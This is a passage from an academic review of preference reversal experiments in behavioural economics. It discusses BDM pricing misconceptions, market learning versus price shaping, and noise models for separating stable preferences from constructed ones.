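Even when choices are unbiased, the values estimated from them depend on how one models the noise. Shubatt and Yang fitted two models to the same collection of nearly 10,000 choice problems. Ordinary expected utility with a standard form of noise gave an exponent of 0.85 on money, which makes a 19% chance of $23.50 worth $3.33. Their own model fitted the choices better and gave an exponent of 0.60, which makes the same bet worth $1.48. The P-bet's estimated value hardly changes, from $4.42 to $4.28. Belzil and Jagelka (2025), in *Separating Preferences from Endogenous Effort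 and Cognitive Noise in Observed Decisions*, similarly estimate that ignoring errors caused by inattention on one common but complex task would distort the typical person's measured risk aversion by 50%.

Asking people how confident they are would not settle which answers to trust. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) compared three methods of identifying choices that people could improve, including one based on confidence. The methods picked out different choices and had conflicting implications about people's real attitudes to risk.

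Shubatt and Yang's best reply is that some of their evidence does not infer true values from choices. In one experiment, people chose phone plans for an imaginary customer whose data use they knew, so the cheaper plan was objectively right. People contradicted themselves on about 5% of repeated problems when one plan was better in nearly every respect, and more than four times as often when the trade-offs were largest. They also chose the wrong plan more often when the trade-offs were largest. The relationship remained after Shubatt and Yang controlled for how much money was at stake. Difficult trade-offs can evidently make people inconsistent even when there is a right answer, so inconsistency alone is not evidence that a true value is missing. But the experiment tested choices rather than prices, and it cannot show that a bet has a right answer in the same sense.

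Shubatt and Yang think the right method depends on what a researcher wants to know, and they do not claim that choosing is always better. They think comparisons between prices can still be informative if the pull affects both prices equally. Prices for two bets with the same odds and similar prizes may therefore rank the bets correctly, even if both prices are too high.

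## Misunderstanding of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak pricing task

Someone can know what a bet is worth to her and still state a different price because she misunderstands how her price affects her payment. Most preference reversal experiments that pay people based on the prices they state use the BDM mechanism, which Becker, DeGroot and Marschak proposed in 1964. Under this mechanism, people do best by stating what the bet is worth to them, but those who don't see why may ask for more than that.

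This kind of mistake would resemble the bias that Loomes and Pogrebna's results seem to require. It would vary greatly between people, since some understand the rule and others don't. It would be consistent within each person, since someone who misreads the rule once will probably misread it again. It also need not be related to which bets that person chooses.

### How the mechanism works

The seller owns a bet and states the lowest price she would accept for it. A random device then draws an offer. If the offer is at least as high as her price, she sells the bet and receives the full offer; otherwise, she keeps the bet and plays it.

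The seller's price decides whether she sells the bet, but not how much she receives. Suppose the bet is worth v to her and she states a higher price, s. If the offer is below v, she keeps the bet, and if it is s or more, she sells and receives the offer. An honest price of v would have led to the same results. But if the offer falls between v and s, she keeps a bet worth only v, whereas an honest price would have earned her more than v. If she states a price below v instead, she will sometimes sell the bet for less than it is worth to her. An honest price is therefore never worse than any other, and it is better whenever an offer can fall between the two.

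Small mistakes in the stated price cost the seller little. If every offer from 0 to B is equally likely, a risk-neutral seller who values a bet at v but states a price of s loses (s − v)²/(2B) on average. When offers run up to $10, a seller who values the $-bet at $3.80 but asks $6 for it loses about 24 cents on average.

### A card worth $2

Experimenters can't observe what a bet is worth to someone, so an odd price might reflect an odd preference. Cason and Plott (2014), in *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition*, removed this doubt by having 245 students sell a card that the experimenter would otherwise redeem for $2. The offer was a hidden random price between $0 and $8. Anyone who prefers more money to less should state a price of $2.

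Only 41 of the students (16.7%) stated a price within 5 cents of the best price. When they repeated the task after seeing the results of the first round, 31.1% did. Their prices tended to be too high and depended on the highest possible offer, which does not affect the best price.

Cason and Plott concluded that many students had mistaken the task for a first-price auction, in which the seller with the lowest asking price wins and receives that price. Some students said they should receive their own asking price. Cason and Plott call this mistake a game form misconception, where the game form is the set of rules that connect people's answers to their payments.

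If the experimenters had not known what the card was worth, they might have concluded that the students were constructing their valuations from the range of offers. Cason and Plott warn that mistakes can "masquerade" as non-standard preferences in this way. The experiment shows that people can give scattered and easily influenced answers about something with a definite value. It can't show that a bet also has a definite value, because it used a card whose $2 value nobody disputes.

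### What the mistake would do to two bets

The card experiment did not involve P-bets or $-bets. The calculations below extend Cason and Plott's idea to preference reversals and are not theirs.

Take a risk-neutral seller, meaning one who cares only about the average payoff. She values a bet at v and thinks that she will receive her own price s whenever the offer is at least s. If offers are spread evenly from 0 to B, the chance of selling is 1 − s/B, so she expects to end up with

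v(s/B) + s(1 − s/B).

This is largest when s = (B + v)/2, halfway between the true value and the highest possible offer. For the $2 card, the mistaken seller should ask $5. Moderate risk aversion would lower her price somewhat.

Suppose she values the P-bet at $4.30 and the $-bet at $3.80, as in the earlier example. The result depends on whether she has the same range of offers in mind for both bets.

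| | True value | Highest offer she expects | Price she asks | Overpricing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-bet, same range | $4.30 | $10.00 | $7.15 | $2.85 |
| $-bet, same range | $3.80 | $10.00 | $6.90 | $3.10 |
| P-bet, range ends at its prize | $4.30 | $4.75 | $4.53 | $0.23 |
| $-bet, range ends at its prize | $3.80 | $23.50 | $13.65 | $9.85 |

With the same range, she overprices both bets by about $3 but still puts the higher price on the P-bet. The gap between her prices is always half the gap between her true values, so the mistake cannot reverse the order by itself. It could still make reversals more common, because random variation can more easily reverse two prices that are close together. If most people prefer the P-bet, most of these extra reversals will be standard ones. But the mistake should be easy to spot, since she is asking $7.15 for a bet that pays at most $4.75.

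If the range of offers for each bet extends up to that bet's prize, the seller overprices the $-bet by nearly $10 and produces a standard reversal. An experimenter might draw offers this way, or the seller might assume that nobody would offer more than the bet could pay. She will price the $-bet higher than the P-bet whenever the difference between their highest possible offers is larger than the amount by which she prefers the P-bet. That will be true of almost any pair, because experimenters give the $-bet a much larger prize.

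Some evidence supports each half of this account. Späth (2023) had people sell an object that was worth 30 tokens to one group and 60 to another, at one euro cent per token. Very few stated the best price, but people asked more for the object when it was worth more. This matches the common-range case, in which the prices are wrong but their order is right. *The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak Mechanism is not Generally Incentive-Compatible in Practice* reports that the upper bound of the offers tends to influence the prices people state.

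A pull toward the middle of the scale would also make prices depend on the highest offer, though more weakly, so this dependence alone doesn't show that sellers made the mistake. Raising the highest offer by $1 should raise a mistaken seller's price by 50 cents, whereas a 25% pull toward the middle would raise it by 12.5 cents.

Loomes and Pogrebna's averages provide another test of the formula. Their participants' choices implied values of £6.55 for a 25% chance of £50 and £8.18 for an 80% chance of £12. Sellers who made the mistake and imagined offers up to each prize would ask about £28.28 and £10.09. The actual averages were £18.32 and £8.87. If everyone else stated the values implied by their choices, about 54% of people would have to make the mistake to explain the first average, and about 36% to explain the second. This is a reasonable fit for such a simple account. But if 54% made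 the mistake, and people who preferred the $-bet were no more likely to make it than anyone else, only about 65% should have valued the $-bet more highly, whereas 85% did.

### Whether people make this particular mistake

Bull, Courty and colleagues (2019), in *Failure of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism in inexperienced subjects*, tested Cason and Plott's explanation that people price badly because they think they are in a first-price auction. If that is right, people should price well when they really are in one. The study broadly replicated the original result. Only 7.9% of participants came within 5 cents of the best price on the first attempt, and 13.5% on the second. But the misconception that explained these prices could not also explain what people did in closely related tasks. When people saw the BDM and first-price tasks together, they treated them as the same, despite a warning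 that they were different.

In *Game form recognition in preference elicitation, cognitive abilities and cognitive load*, Drichoutis and Nayga (2020) compared the BDM task with the simpler first-price task. They gave 269 students in Athens a card worth €5 to sell against a hidden offer of up to €8. About half the students used the BDM mechanism, where the best asking price is €5. The rest did the first-price task, in which they received their own asking price if they sold, so the best price for a risk-neutral seller was €6.50. While pricing the card, students had to remember either one letter or a string of six. Drichoutis and Nayga expected that if people confuse the BDM task with the first-price task, those remembering six letters would do so more often.

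| BDM group | Prices within 4% of €5 | Prices within 4% of €6.50 |
|---|---|---|
| One letter to remember | 15% | 2% |
| Six letters to remember | 5% | 11% |

When Drichoutis and Nayga fitted statistical models to all the prices, the first-price model did no better than a model of people who understood the task and made errors, although the extra load had at first seemed to produce the predicted mistake. Under the heavier load, prices were hard to distinguish from random ones. In a model that allowed for both kinds of people, nearly all the prices under heavy load were classified as the mistake, but only when Drichoutis and Nayga assumed that the students were risk-neutral. When they used the students' estimated risk aversion instead, the mistake no longer appeared in the results. The same check on Cason and Plott's data still gave an estimated probability of about 65% for the mistake, so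 the two groups of students may really have differed.

The students' accounts are stronger evidence against Cason and Plott's explanation. After the hidden offer appeared, students who thought they had sold the card wrote down how much they expected to receive. In the BDM group, 96 of 113 answers gave the offer, which was correct, and only 8 gave the student's own asking price. Seeing the offer may have helped some students work out the rule, but it seems unlikely that most had believed something else a moment earlier.

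Finding few BDM prices near €6.50 is weak evidence that people understood the BDM rule, because even in the first-price group only about one in ten prices were close to that amount. Someone could mistakenly expect to receive her own price and still not work out which price would be best.

The economist Shengwu Li has suggested why the best price might be hard to see. He calls a mechanism obviously strategy-proof if the worst result of answering honestly is at least as good as the best result of answering in any other way. The BDM mechanism fails this test because a student who asks €6 for the €5 card might receive €8, while one who asks €5 might receive only €5. To see that €5 is still the better price, a student has to compare the two prices at each possible offer. Li found that people followed the best strategy significantly more often in an auction with a rising price, which passes his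 test, than in an equivalent auction with sealed bids, which does not.

### Buying and selling prices

Much of the debate about Cason and Plott concerns the endowment effect, in which people ask more to give up a good than they would pay to get it. Misunderstanding could cause this gap between two prices for one good much more easily than it could cause a preference reversal, which is a change in how people rank two goods.

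A buyer might make the corresponding mistake and think that she will pay her own bid whenever it is at least as high as the random price. If she is risk-neutral, her best bid is then v/2. Since the mistaken seller asks (B + v)/2, the selling price exceeds the buying price by B/2, whatever the good is worth. With prices of up to $8, the gap would be $4 for both a mug and a pen. But as long as the price range is the same for both goods, buyers and sellers would still put the higher price on the one they value more. Evidence about whether misconceptions cause gaps between selling and buying prices is therefore not by itself evidence about whether they cause preference reversals.

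Bartling, Engl and Weber (2014), in *Game Form Misconceptions Do Not Explain the Endowment Effect*, looked for the gap between buying and selling prices among people who clearly understood the task. They gave 140 students in Zurich a price list instead of asking for a single price. Each row showed a price between 0 and 20 Swiss francs and what the student would end up with by trading or not trading. Students first bought or sold a card worth 8.50 francs. They also had to calculate their payoff at each of the 21 prices, with a bonus for getting them all right on the first attempt.

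On this version of the task, 70.5% of students made the best choices, compared with 16.7% in Cason and Plott's first round. The layout may not explain the whole difference, because the two experiments differed in several ways and the list also accepted any valuation between 8 and 9 francs. Still, each row is an ordinary choice, and when a row shows the payment, it is hard to believe that you are setting it yourself.

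The students then traded a box of chocolates in the same way. Bartling and colleagues separated out the 81 students who had made the best choices for the card and calculated every payoff correctly on their first attempt in both parts.

| | Average buying price | Average selling price | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understood the task | 4.63 francs | 7.65 francs | 3.02 francs |
| Made at least one mistake | 5.00 francs | 9.91 francs | 4.91 francs |

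Students who understood the task still showed a large gap. Those who made mistakes showed a larger one, mainly because they asked more when selling, although the difference in selling prices was not quite statistically significant. Misunderstanding may therefore have widened the gap but didn't create it. In a later version of the paper, Bartling and colleagues claim only that a gap can arise without misunderstanding, which the data support better.

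Nobody in this experiment priced two bets, so it offers only indirect evidence about preference reversals. But it weakens the assumption that odd selling prices will go away once people understand the rule.

### Sellers who understand the rule but violate expected utility theory

In the late 1980s, several economists argued that even a seller who understands the BDM mechanism perfectly may do best to state a price other than her certainty equivalent.

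The proof that people do best by stating their true value compares that price with any other, one offer at a time. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (1991), in *Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods*, show that this step relies on the independence axiom of expected utility theory when the item being priced is a bet. Under this axiom, someone who prefers X to Y must also prefer a chance of X to the same chance of Y, if the two gambles are otherwise identical. Many people violate it. In the valuations collected by Cubitt and colleagues, most people ranked a sure £22.50 above an 80% chance of £30, but ranked a 20% chance of £30 above a 25% chance of £22.50.

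Suppose someone with both of these preferences owns the 80% chance of £30 and has to decide in advance whether she would sell it for £22.50. For simplicity, assume that this offer has a 25% chance of coming up and that she receives nothing otherwise. Planning to sell gives her a 25% chance of £22.50, while planning to keep the bet gives her a 20% chance of £30, which she prefers. She will therefore ask for more than £22.50, although she would accept £22.50 if someone offered it to her directly.

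In 1987, Karni and Safra proved a general result of this kind for theories in which preferences are transitive and people treat a gamble over gambles as a single gamble with the same overall odds. In every such theory that violates independence, there is some pair of gambles for which the best BDM prices contradict the person's true preference. Karni and Safra also constructed an example that gave the standard reversal but, as Loomes and colleagues note, had no general explanation of why it is so much more common than the opposite one.

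Segal reached a similar conclusion in 1988 with a different argument. In his account, a seller thinks about the task in stages instead of working out the overall odds. She first considers whether the random offer will reach her price, and replaces the range of offers she might get if it does with a single sum she finds equally good. Segal showed that such a seller could prefer the P-bet but state a higher price for the $-bet.

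Holt (1986) objected to paying people for one randomly drawn decision. If people see the whole experiment as one large gamble, their answer to one question may depend on the others. Holt argued that people who really prefer the $-bet might then choose the P-bet, so that choices could be distorted as well as prices. Harrison and Swarthout did get different results with payment procedures that rely on the independence axiom than with procedures that do not.

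None of this justifies the pricing errors of the students who sold the $2 card. Whatever the offer, a price of $2 gives a seller at least as much money as any other price would, so it is the best price whether or not her preferences satisfy the independence axiom. The issue is less simple for goods other than money, as the title of *The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism is not necessarily incentive compatible, even for non-random goods* indicates.

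### Experiments that avoid the objection

Cox and Epstein (1989), in *Preference Reversals Without the Independence Axiom*, compared a direct choice between two gambles with a pair of valuation tasks, using a design that did not depend on the independence axiom. A substantial share of people's answers still contradicted each other. This is useful evidence against the theoretical objection, although a high total is weaker evidence than an imbalance between the two kinds of contradiction.

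Loomes and colleagues had participants choose between pairs of options drawn from a P-bet, a $-bet and a sure amount, without stating any prices. Circular choices could run in either direction, and the cycle in which participants chose the P-bet over the $-bet corresponds to a standard reversal.

Holt's argument cannot explain why cycles in one direction should be more common. If the experimenter pays for one of the three choices, each equally likely to be drawn, both cycles give a person a one-third chance of receiving each option. Someone who treats the experiment as one large gamble therefore has no reason to favour either cycle. Yet Loomes and colleagues found systematic cycles resembling the standard reversal, and the BDM mechanism cannot be responsible because nobody stated a price. Regret theory predicts this direction because it assumes that people give disproportionate weight to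 large differences between what they get and what they could have had. This makes the $-bet's prize especially attractive beside a modest sure amount.

Loomes and Pogrebna's later warning about uneven noise weakens this evidence for circular preferences. But it does not strengthen the objection to the BDM mechanism, because that objection concerns neither noise nor choices made without prices. Braga concludes that later experiments contradicted the explanations of Holt and of Karni and Safra.

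### How much misunderstanding can explain

People reverse their preferences even when there is no payment rule to misunderstand. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments, the imbalance toward standard reversals was larger when students only imagined selling the bets than when they sold them through the BDM mechanism. The BDM experiment was small, so the difference may mean little. But if misunderstanding the mechanism were the main cause of reversals, they should be much rarer when the mechanism isn't used. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman paid one group under a scheme other than BDM and found no systematic difference between that group and one that answered hypothetically.

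A defender of the misconception account could reply that people may ask for a lot in an imaginary sale out of bargaining habit, without thinking about any mechanism, because doing so is sensible when a real buyer might agree. Grether and Plott tested this by removing the language of selling, and reversals were about as common as before. Li and Loomes's participants stated cash values for hypothetical delayed payments, and these values still exceeded the ones implied by their choices.

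Ratings are useful here because a person who rates a bet does not have to name a selling price. Schkade and Johnson found that attractiveness ratings often contradicted prices, but this does not refute the misconception account, since inflated prices could contradict accurate ratings. The eye-tracking experiment by Alós-Ferrer and colleagues provides better evidence against that account because it found a discrepancy that involves no prices. People favoured the $-bet somewhat less often when ranking than when choosing. Pricing caused a much larger shift, and misunderstanding could account for part of it.

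Shubatt and Yang's participants preferred the P-bet when they chose, but usually valued the $-bet more highly on price lists. If people handle lists as well as the students in Zurich did, a widespread belief that they would receive their own asking price is unlikely to explain this reversal. Kim and Hoffman (2015) kept the BDM mechanism but let people watch the bets being played before they made any decisions. Participants' selling prices then agreed with their choices, which suggests that they had needed to learn about the bets more than about the mechanism.

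Misunderstanding probably inflates some prices in BDM experiments, and it could inflate the prices of $-bets in particular if people expect offers to rise with the prize, but it is unlikely to be the main cause of reversals. To measure how much it contributes to reversals, experimenters could use Bartling and colleagues' checks to find people who understand the pricing task, then have those people choose between P-bets and $-bets and price each bet.

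## Whether practice, feedback and markets remove the discrepancy

People in these experiments usually price unfamiliar bets under unfamiliar rules, so they might stop reversing their preferences with practice. Charles Plott, who had tried with Grether to remove the effect in 1979, developed this idea into a general theory in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). According to his discovered preference hypothesis, people have coherent preferences but often fail to act on them at first because they are only partly aware of their situation. Plott argued that practice, incentives and feedback help them discover those preferences.

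Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, in *Do anomalies disappear in repeated markets?* (2003), tested this idea against a rival, the shaping hypothesis. It holds that people with imprecise preferences use market prices as cues and move their own valuations toward them, even when those prices contain no information about what a good is worth to them.

Both hypotheses predict that people's answers will settle, but they differ on where. Suppose an experimenter randomly divides people into two groups and leads one to expect high prices. If people discover their preferences, both groups should eventually value a bet about equally, and each person's prices should rank the bets in the same order as her choices. If markets shape preferences, the group that expected high prices may keep pricing the bet higher. Choices and prices could still come to agree, but only if market prices happened to lead people to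 that result.

### How a market could correct a price

*Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) describes how feedback could lead people to their true values. In the process it calls market discipline, people correct mistakes that have left them worse off.

Suppose a woman values the $-bet at $3.80 but asks $6 for it in an auction where everyone who asks less than the market price sells at that price. If the market price is $5, she misses a chance to sell for $1.20 more than the bet is worth to her, so she should ask for less next time. If the market price is below $3.80 or above $6, her high price costs her nothing, as under the BDM mechanism, so she has no reason to change it.

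Market discipline works mainly on people whose values are close to the market price. After enough rounds, the market price should reflect what the good is truly worth to the marginal trader, but other people may go on asking too much or too little.

The woman who missed the sale at $5 would also lower her price if she were just copying the market, so prices that move toward the market price are evidence for both hypotheses.

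### Money pumps

When people's choices and prices conflicted, Chu and Chu (1990) put them through a cycle of trades that lost them money, much like the money pump that Lichtenstein and Slovic had described to their students. People quickly stopped giving answers that exposed them to these losses, even with new pairs of bets. Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003) found that the effect extended to hypothetical lotteries with prizes such as seeing a grizzly bear. Cherry and Shogren (2007) obtained similar effects by teaching people about money pumps with made-up examples, without taking any of their money.

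These experiments are the best evidence that agreement between choices and prices can carry over to new options. But people can escape a money pump by learning to put the higher price on whichever bet they would choose. That rule works for any pair of bets and doesn't require knowing what either bet is worth.

People became more consistent mainly by lowering their prices for $-bets, perhaps because they recognised those prices as mistakes. But someone who has just lost money by buying a $-bet at her own high price could also lower it simply to avoid another loss. Cherry and Shogren found that people then tended to value other low-probability lotteries less too, even when they were not comparing them with a P-bet. They may have learned that they overprice such lotteries, or just become wary of them.

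Loomes and colleagues doubt that we can learn much about ordinary markets from money pumps. Few people ever lose money to someone through a cycle of trades within a few minutes, except in confidence tricks.

### Repeated auctions

Repeated auctions are closer to ordinary trading. Cox and Grether (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, used a second-price auction, in which the person with the lowest asking price sells at the second-lowest asking price. In the first round, people showed the usual reversals whether or not they were playing for money. After five rounds, their prices generally agreed with their choices, and standard reversals were no more common than non-standard ones. When people priced bets individually under the BDM mechanism, the results were similar to the auction's in the first round but different by the fifth.

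The auction could also have produced this result without discovery. Suppose five sellers ask $3, $4, $6, $8 and $10 for the $-bet, and $3.80, $4.10, $4.30, $4.40 and $4.50 for the P-bet. The middle seller asks $6 for the $-bet and $4.30 for the P-bet, but the market prices are $4 and $4.10. If all five sellers copy the market prices in the next round, they will all price the P-bet higher without having learned anything about the bets. Cox and Grether found that people asked for more after seeing higher market prices.

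Loomes and colleagues avoided this problem by setting the market price at the median of the group's answers. The median stays where it is if everyone moves toward it, so copying alone cannot change the price. They assigned 175 students to 33 trading groups. The $-bet offered a 19% chance of £18 and the P-bet an 81% chance of £4. Each group bought and sold both bets in separate six-round auctions, and each student chose between the bets at the end.

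| | First round | Sixth round |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between selling and buying price, $-bet | £1.46 | £0.53 |
| Average gap between selling and buying price, P-bet | £0.60 | £0.40 |
| Standard and non-standard reversals, selling prices | 49 and 10 | 42 and 19 |
| Standard and non-standard reversals, buying prices | 39 and 10 | 41 and 12 |

Trading greatly reduced the gap between selling and buying prices, and by the sixth round the gap in market prices was no longer statistically significant. But people reversed their preferences about as often as before. The asymmetry between standard and non-standard reversals fell from 22 percentage points to 13 with selling prices and stayed at 17 with buying prices.

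Market discipline should work best on students whose prices were close to the market price. In the sixth round, 58 students had selling prices for both bets within 50p of the market price. Of these, 17 still showed the standard reversal and 5 showed the non-standard one.

The groups' selling prices provide some evidence for discovery. In the first round, ten of the 33 groups had a higher market price for the $-bet although most members chose the P-bet, and by the sixth round only three did. With buying prices, however, the number rose from five to eight. These numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion.

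Each student chose only once, so random error in choosing could account for some of the remaining reversals. The two-error model can fit the buying prices from the sixth round almost perfectly, but only if people choose the wrong bet at least 36% of the time. That is hard to believe, because people offered the same choice twice usually repeat their answer.

Loomes and colleagues suggest that trading corrects some mistakes better than others. A seller who asks for too much because she misunderstands the payment rule may realize her mistake when she fails to sell, but one who starts from the prize and adjusts downward too little may fully understand the auction and still have no reason to doubt her price.

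### When practice goes too far

In Loomes and colleagues' auctions, nobody found out what a bet paid until the end. When people see the results after each round, they have another reason to change their prices. In *Market experience eliminates some anomalies*, Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009) report two experiments with repeated markets. They found strong evidence that people reduced their bids after bad outcomes, but little evidence that people copied earlier prices.

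Braga and colleagues found that a moderate amount of trading eliminated the usual asymmetry, but further trading produced the opposite one, in which people chose the $-bet but priced the P-bet higher. If they had stopped when the usual asymmetry disappeared, they might have concluded that people had discovered their true preferences.

People may have lowered their prices too far because they cut them a little after every loss. A $-bet with a 19% chance of winning loses about four times in five, so someone who does this will keep lowering her price, whatever the bet is worth to her. Her prices will agree with her choices for a while as they fall from too high to too low.

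### Why answers might settle

Answers can settle down for at least four reasons, and experimenters can test for each one.

| Why answers settle | Where they settle | A way to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| People learn how the task works | At the values they had all along | Train people in the task before they see the bets |
| People learn what the bets are like | At values that reflect their experience of the bets | Let people watch the bets before they answer |
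| People copy market prices | Near the prices they have seen | Give random groups different price cues |
| People repeat their own answers | Near their first answers | Influence the first answers, then ask about new options |

*Repeated Rounds with Price Feedback in Experimental Auction Valuation* (Corrigan, Drichoutis and colleagues, 2011) tested training and price feedback together. The researchers disagreed about whether experimenters should show people market prices, so they designed the experiment jointly. In Athens, 71 students chose between the bets in three pairs and then bid for each bet in ten rounds of a second-price auction. Some saw the price after each round, while others learned only who had won.

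Reversals generally became less common with repetition, but students who saw prices reversed more often in the early rounds than those who did not. By the tenth round, both groups reversed about equally often. Thorough training, which included a quiz and five practice auctions for real snacks, made little difference. Repetition seems to have helped, but price feedback does not explain why. The results group all reversals together, so the decline may mean only that people's answers became less noisy.

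In a second experiment, Corrigan and colleagues auctioned tokens with a known cash value. Seeing the market price led people to bid further from the best bid. Market prices can evidently make bids less accurate even when people have been told the true value.

Kim and Hoffman's *Pre-Play Learning and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (2018) better tests whether people need to learn about the bets. Before making any decisions, 42 students watched the experimenter play each bet ten times, and another 35 did not. No one saw other people's prices, so copying could not affect the results. The P-bet offered a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4, and the $-bet an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16, with small losses otherwise.

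| | Watched the bets | Did not watch |
|---|---|---|
| Average price of the P-bet, among people who chose it | $5.16 | $3.94 |
| Average price of the $-bet, among the same people | $4.41 | $4.26 |
| Reversals among people who chose the P-bet | 7 of 26 (27%) | 9 of 16 (56%) |
| Reversals among people who chose the $-bet | 1 of 10 (10%) | 2 of 14 (14%) |

People who watched the bets reversed less often, although with so few students, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Their average prices also agreed with their choices. But their average price for the P-bet was $5.16, and that bet never pays more than $4, so some people asked for more than they could win. Part of the excess may come from a few students who gave inconsistent answers, some of whose prices Kim and Hoffman recorded as $9.99. Even so, watching the bets seems to have put the two prices in the right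 order without making the P-bet's price more accurate.

Kim and Hoffman think that students who had not watched the bets gave too much weight to the small chance of losing $1 on the P-bet. This could explain why those students' prices were lower, but not why the other students' prices exceeded $4.

### Separating discovery from shaping

Isoni, Brooks and colleagues (2016), in *Do markets reveal preferences or shape them?*, tested directly whether prices settle at the same level from different starting points. In repeated auctions, 204 students sold a bet with a 95% chance of £1 and a 5% chance of £50. First, they predicted the market price in another group by choosing from a list of price ranges, which contained no information about the bet's value. One list began with "£20 or more" and had £10 to £14.90 in the middle. The other began with £1 to £2 and had £3.10 to £4 in the middle.

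Students who saw the high list predicted an average price of £12.11, compared with £6.72 among those who saw the low list. They also asked for more in the first round, before they could have learned anything from trading. Seven more rounds followed in which market discipline could remove the difference.

| | High list | Low list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average market price, round 1 | £10.19 | £6.90 | £3.29 |
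| Average market price, round 8 | £6.33 | £4.38 | £1.95 |

Both prices moved toward the bet's expected value of £3.45, and the difference between them shrank but was still statistically significant in the eighth round. More rounds might have removed it, although Isoni and colleagues estimated that the prices were heading toward £6.35 and £4.75.

Another part of the experiment let people see market prices without making costly mistakes. Some students owned a bet with an 80% chance of £2 and a 20% chance of £9, worth £3.40 on average. They traded alongside owners of much better bets, which kept the market price between £7 and £9. Nearly all of them could expect to sell at a very good price even if they asked for too much, so they had no reason to change their asking prices to avoid losses. If their asking prices rose anyway, the market price must have influenced them. These students then traded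 only with other owners of the same bet, so asking too much could again lose them a sale.

Isoni and colleagues found large shaping effects in both parts of the experiment. Market discipline sometimes weakened these effects but never eliminated them. Even so, the researchers think people have underlying preferences of some kind, which irrelevant cues can influence for a long time.

This experiment is the strongest evidence against the view that people discover their true values as their prices converge, because a person's prices can settle at a level that depends on which list she saw. But nobody in the experiment chose between two bets, so it doesn't show whether the cues also affect agreement between choices and prices. To test that, researchers would need to randomly assign people to groups that see different price cues for some bets, then have everyone price new bets and choose between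 them. Even if people learned to match their prices to their choices, the groups might still value the new bets differently.

### Preferences that settle through choosing

People can also develop steady preferences without a market. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, studied this by having 84 students listen to annoying sounds in exchange for points that determined most of their pay. The sounds differed in loudness, length and the number of points they earned. At first, one group only read descriptions of the sounds, and a second also heard them. A third group chose between two sounds when one was clearly worse, and a fourth faced real trade-offs, such as a louder sound that earned more points. Everyone then compared ten new sounds in all 45 possible pairs.

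Preferences stabilized fastest among the students who had faced real trade-offs. In two further studies, making choices and repeating them also increased stability. Hoeffler and Ariely conclude that people construct their preferences when they first encounter a type of product, but become more like the consumers described in economic theory as they gain experience.

The students' preferences carried over to new sounds, but each new sound earned the same points as an earlier one and was only half a second longer and one step louder. The students also never stated a price, so the experiment shows that practice can make choices consistent with one another, but not that it makes them consistent with prices.

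Stability also does not show that the students had discovered an existing preference. People who decide early that loudness matters more than length may keep to that decision to save effort. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec found that arbitrary first valuations continued to influence people's prices in repeated markets.

An experiment on the endowment effect also suggests that practice in choosing can matter more than familiarity with the goods. Humphrey, Lindsay and Starmer (2012) let some people consume the goods beforehand and gave others practice in choosing. Consuming the goods did not affect people's willingness to trade, but practice in choosing made them trade more.

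## What data could separate the two views

Training, incentives and trading all affect how often people reverse their preferences, but we cannot use this evidence to tell stable preferences from constructed ones unless we limit what counts as error. As the first section explained, a latent utility can fit any answers if the bias is unrestricted.

Suppose people choose among, price and rate 20 bets, and the experimenter has averaged out the noise and put all the answers on one scale. She has 60 numbers to explain, one for each bet in each response mode. Assigning each bet a latent utility gives her 20 adjustable quantities. If she treats choices as unbiased, the biases in pricing and rating give her 40 more, so she can fit any 60 numbers. More bets would not help, because each bet adds a utility and two biases along with its three numbers.

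A researcher can test the hypothesis only if the biases follow some rule. If the bias in each response mode is a fixed amount plus a fixed fraction of the bet's prize, the biases in pricing and rating can be described with only two numbers each. The hypothesis then has 24 adjustable quantities to fit 60 results, and most possible results would contradict it.

The constructed-preference view is just as hard to test without restrictions, because it can also fit all 60 numbers by assigning each bet a separate value in each response mode. Machine learning researchers who infer rewards from human behaviour face a similar problem, because many rewards can explain the same behaviour.

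### Noise without bias

O'Donoghue and colleagues restrict the error by assuming that there is no bias at all. In their model, a person compares a bet with a sure amount y. The bet is truly worth y* to her, but noise shifts that value whenever she answers. She chooses the money if y is at least y* + ε_c, and if someone asks her what the bet is worth, she states y* + ε_v. Preferences are stable if y* is the same in both tasks. Her chance of choosing the money, and her chance of stating a value no higher than y, are then

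P_c = F_c(y − y*) and P_v = F_v(y − y*),

where F_c and F_v are the cumulative distributions of the two kinds of noise.

Assuming no bias is not enough to separate the two views, because if the noise only has to average zero, P_c and P_v can take any values between 0 and 1. Suppose a bet is truly worth $4 to a woman. When she chooses, she acts four times out of five as if it were worth $3.75, and otherwise as if it were worth $5. When she states a value, she says $5 four times out of five and otherwise zero. Both average $4. But if the alternative is a sure $4.50, she takes the money four times out of five, and she also values the bet at more than $4.50 four times out of five.

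O'Donoghue and colleagues assume that the noise is symmetric, so an error of any given size is as likely to be too high as too low. If a sure amount is worth more to a person than a bet, she will take it at least half the time and value the bet below it at least half the time. If the sure amount is worth less to her, both probabilities are at most one half. So if her preferences are stable, her choice and valuation probabilities will be on the same side of one half. They can still differ a lot, because the probability is closer to one half in the noisier response mode.

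The proof requires only that the two kinds of noise have the same median. The woman in the example breaks the rule because her median value is $3.75 when she chooses and $5 when she states a value. Loomes and Pogrebna came close to testing this rule on individuals by asking each question repeatedly, and most participants broke it.

### From one person to a group

In most experiments, each person answers each question only once, so the results show only what share of the group chose the safer option and what share valued it more highly. One share can be above half and the other below half even if no individual breaks the rule.

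A group can favour the safer option in 75% of its choices but only 25% of its valuations even if everyone's preferences are stable. This would happen if half the group preferred the safer option and always chose it, but were equally likely to value either option more highly, while the other half preferred the riskier option and always valued it more highly, but chose at random.

This group is possible only because people who prefer different options also make different kinds of errors. If noise is unrelated to preferences, fewer results are possible. If preferences are also spread symmetrically around the group's average, the rule for individuals applies to the group. In the table, C is the share that chose the safer option and V is the share that valued it more.

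| Assumptions besides stable preferences | What the shares must satisfy | Portion of all possible results |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric noise | C and V differ by at most 50 points | Three quarters |
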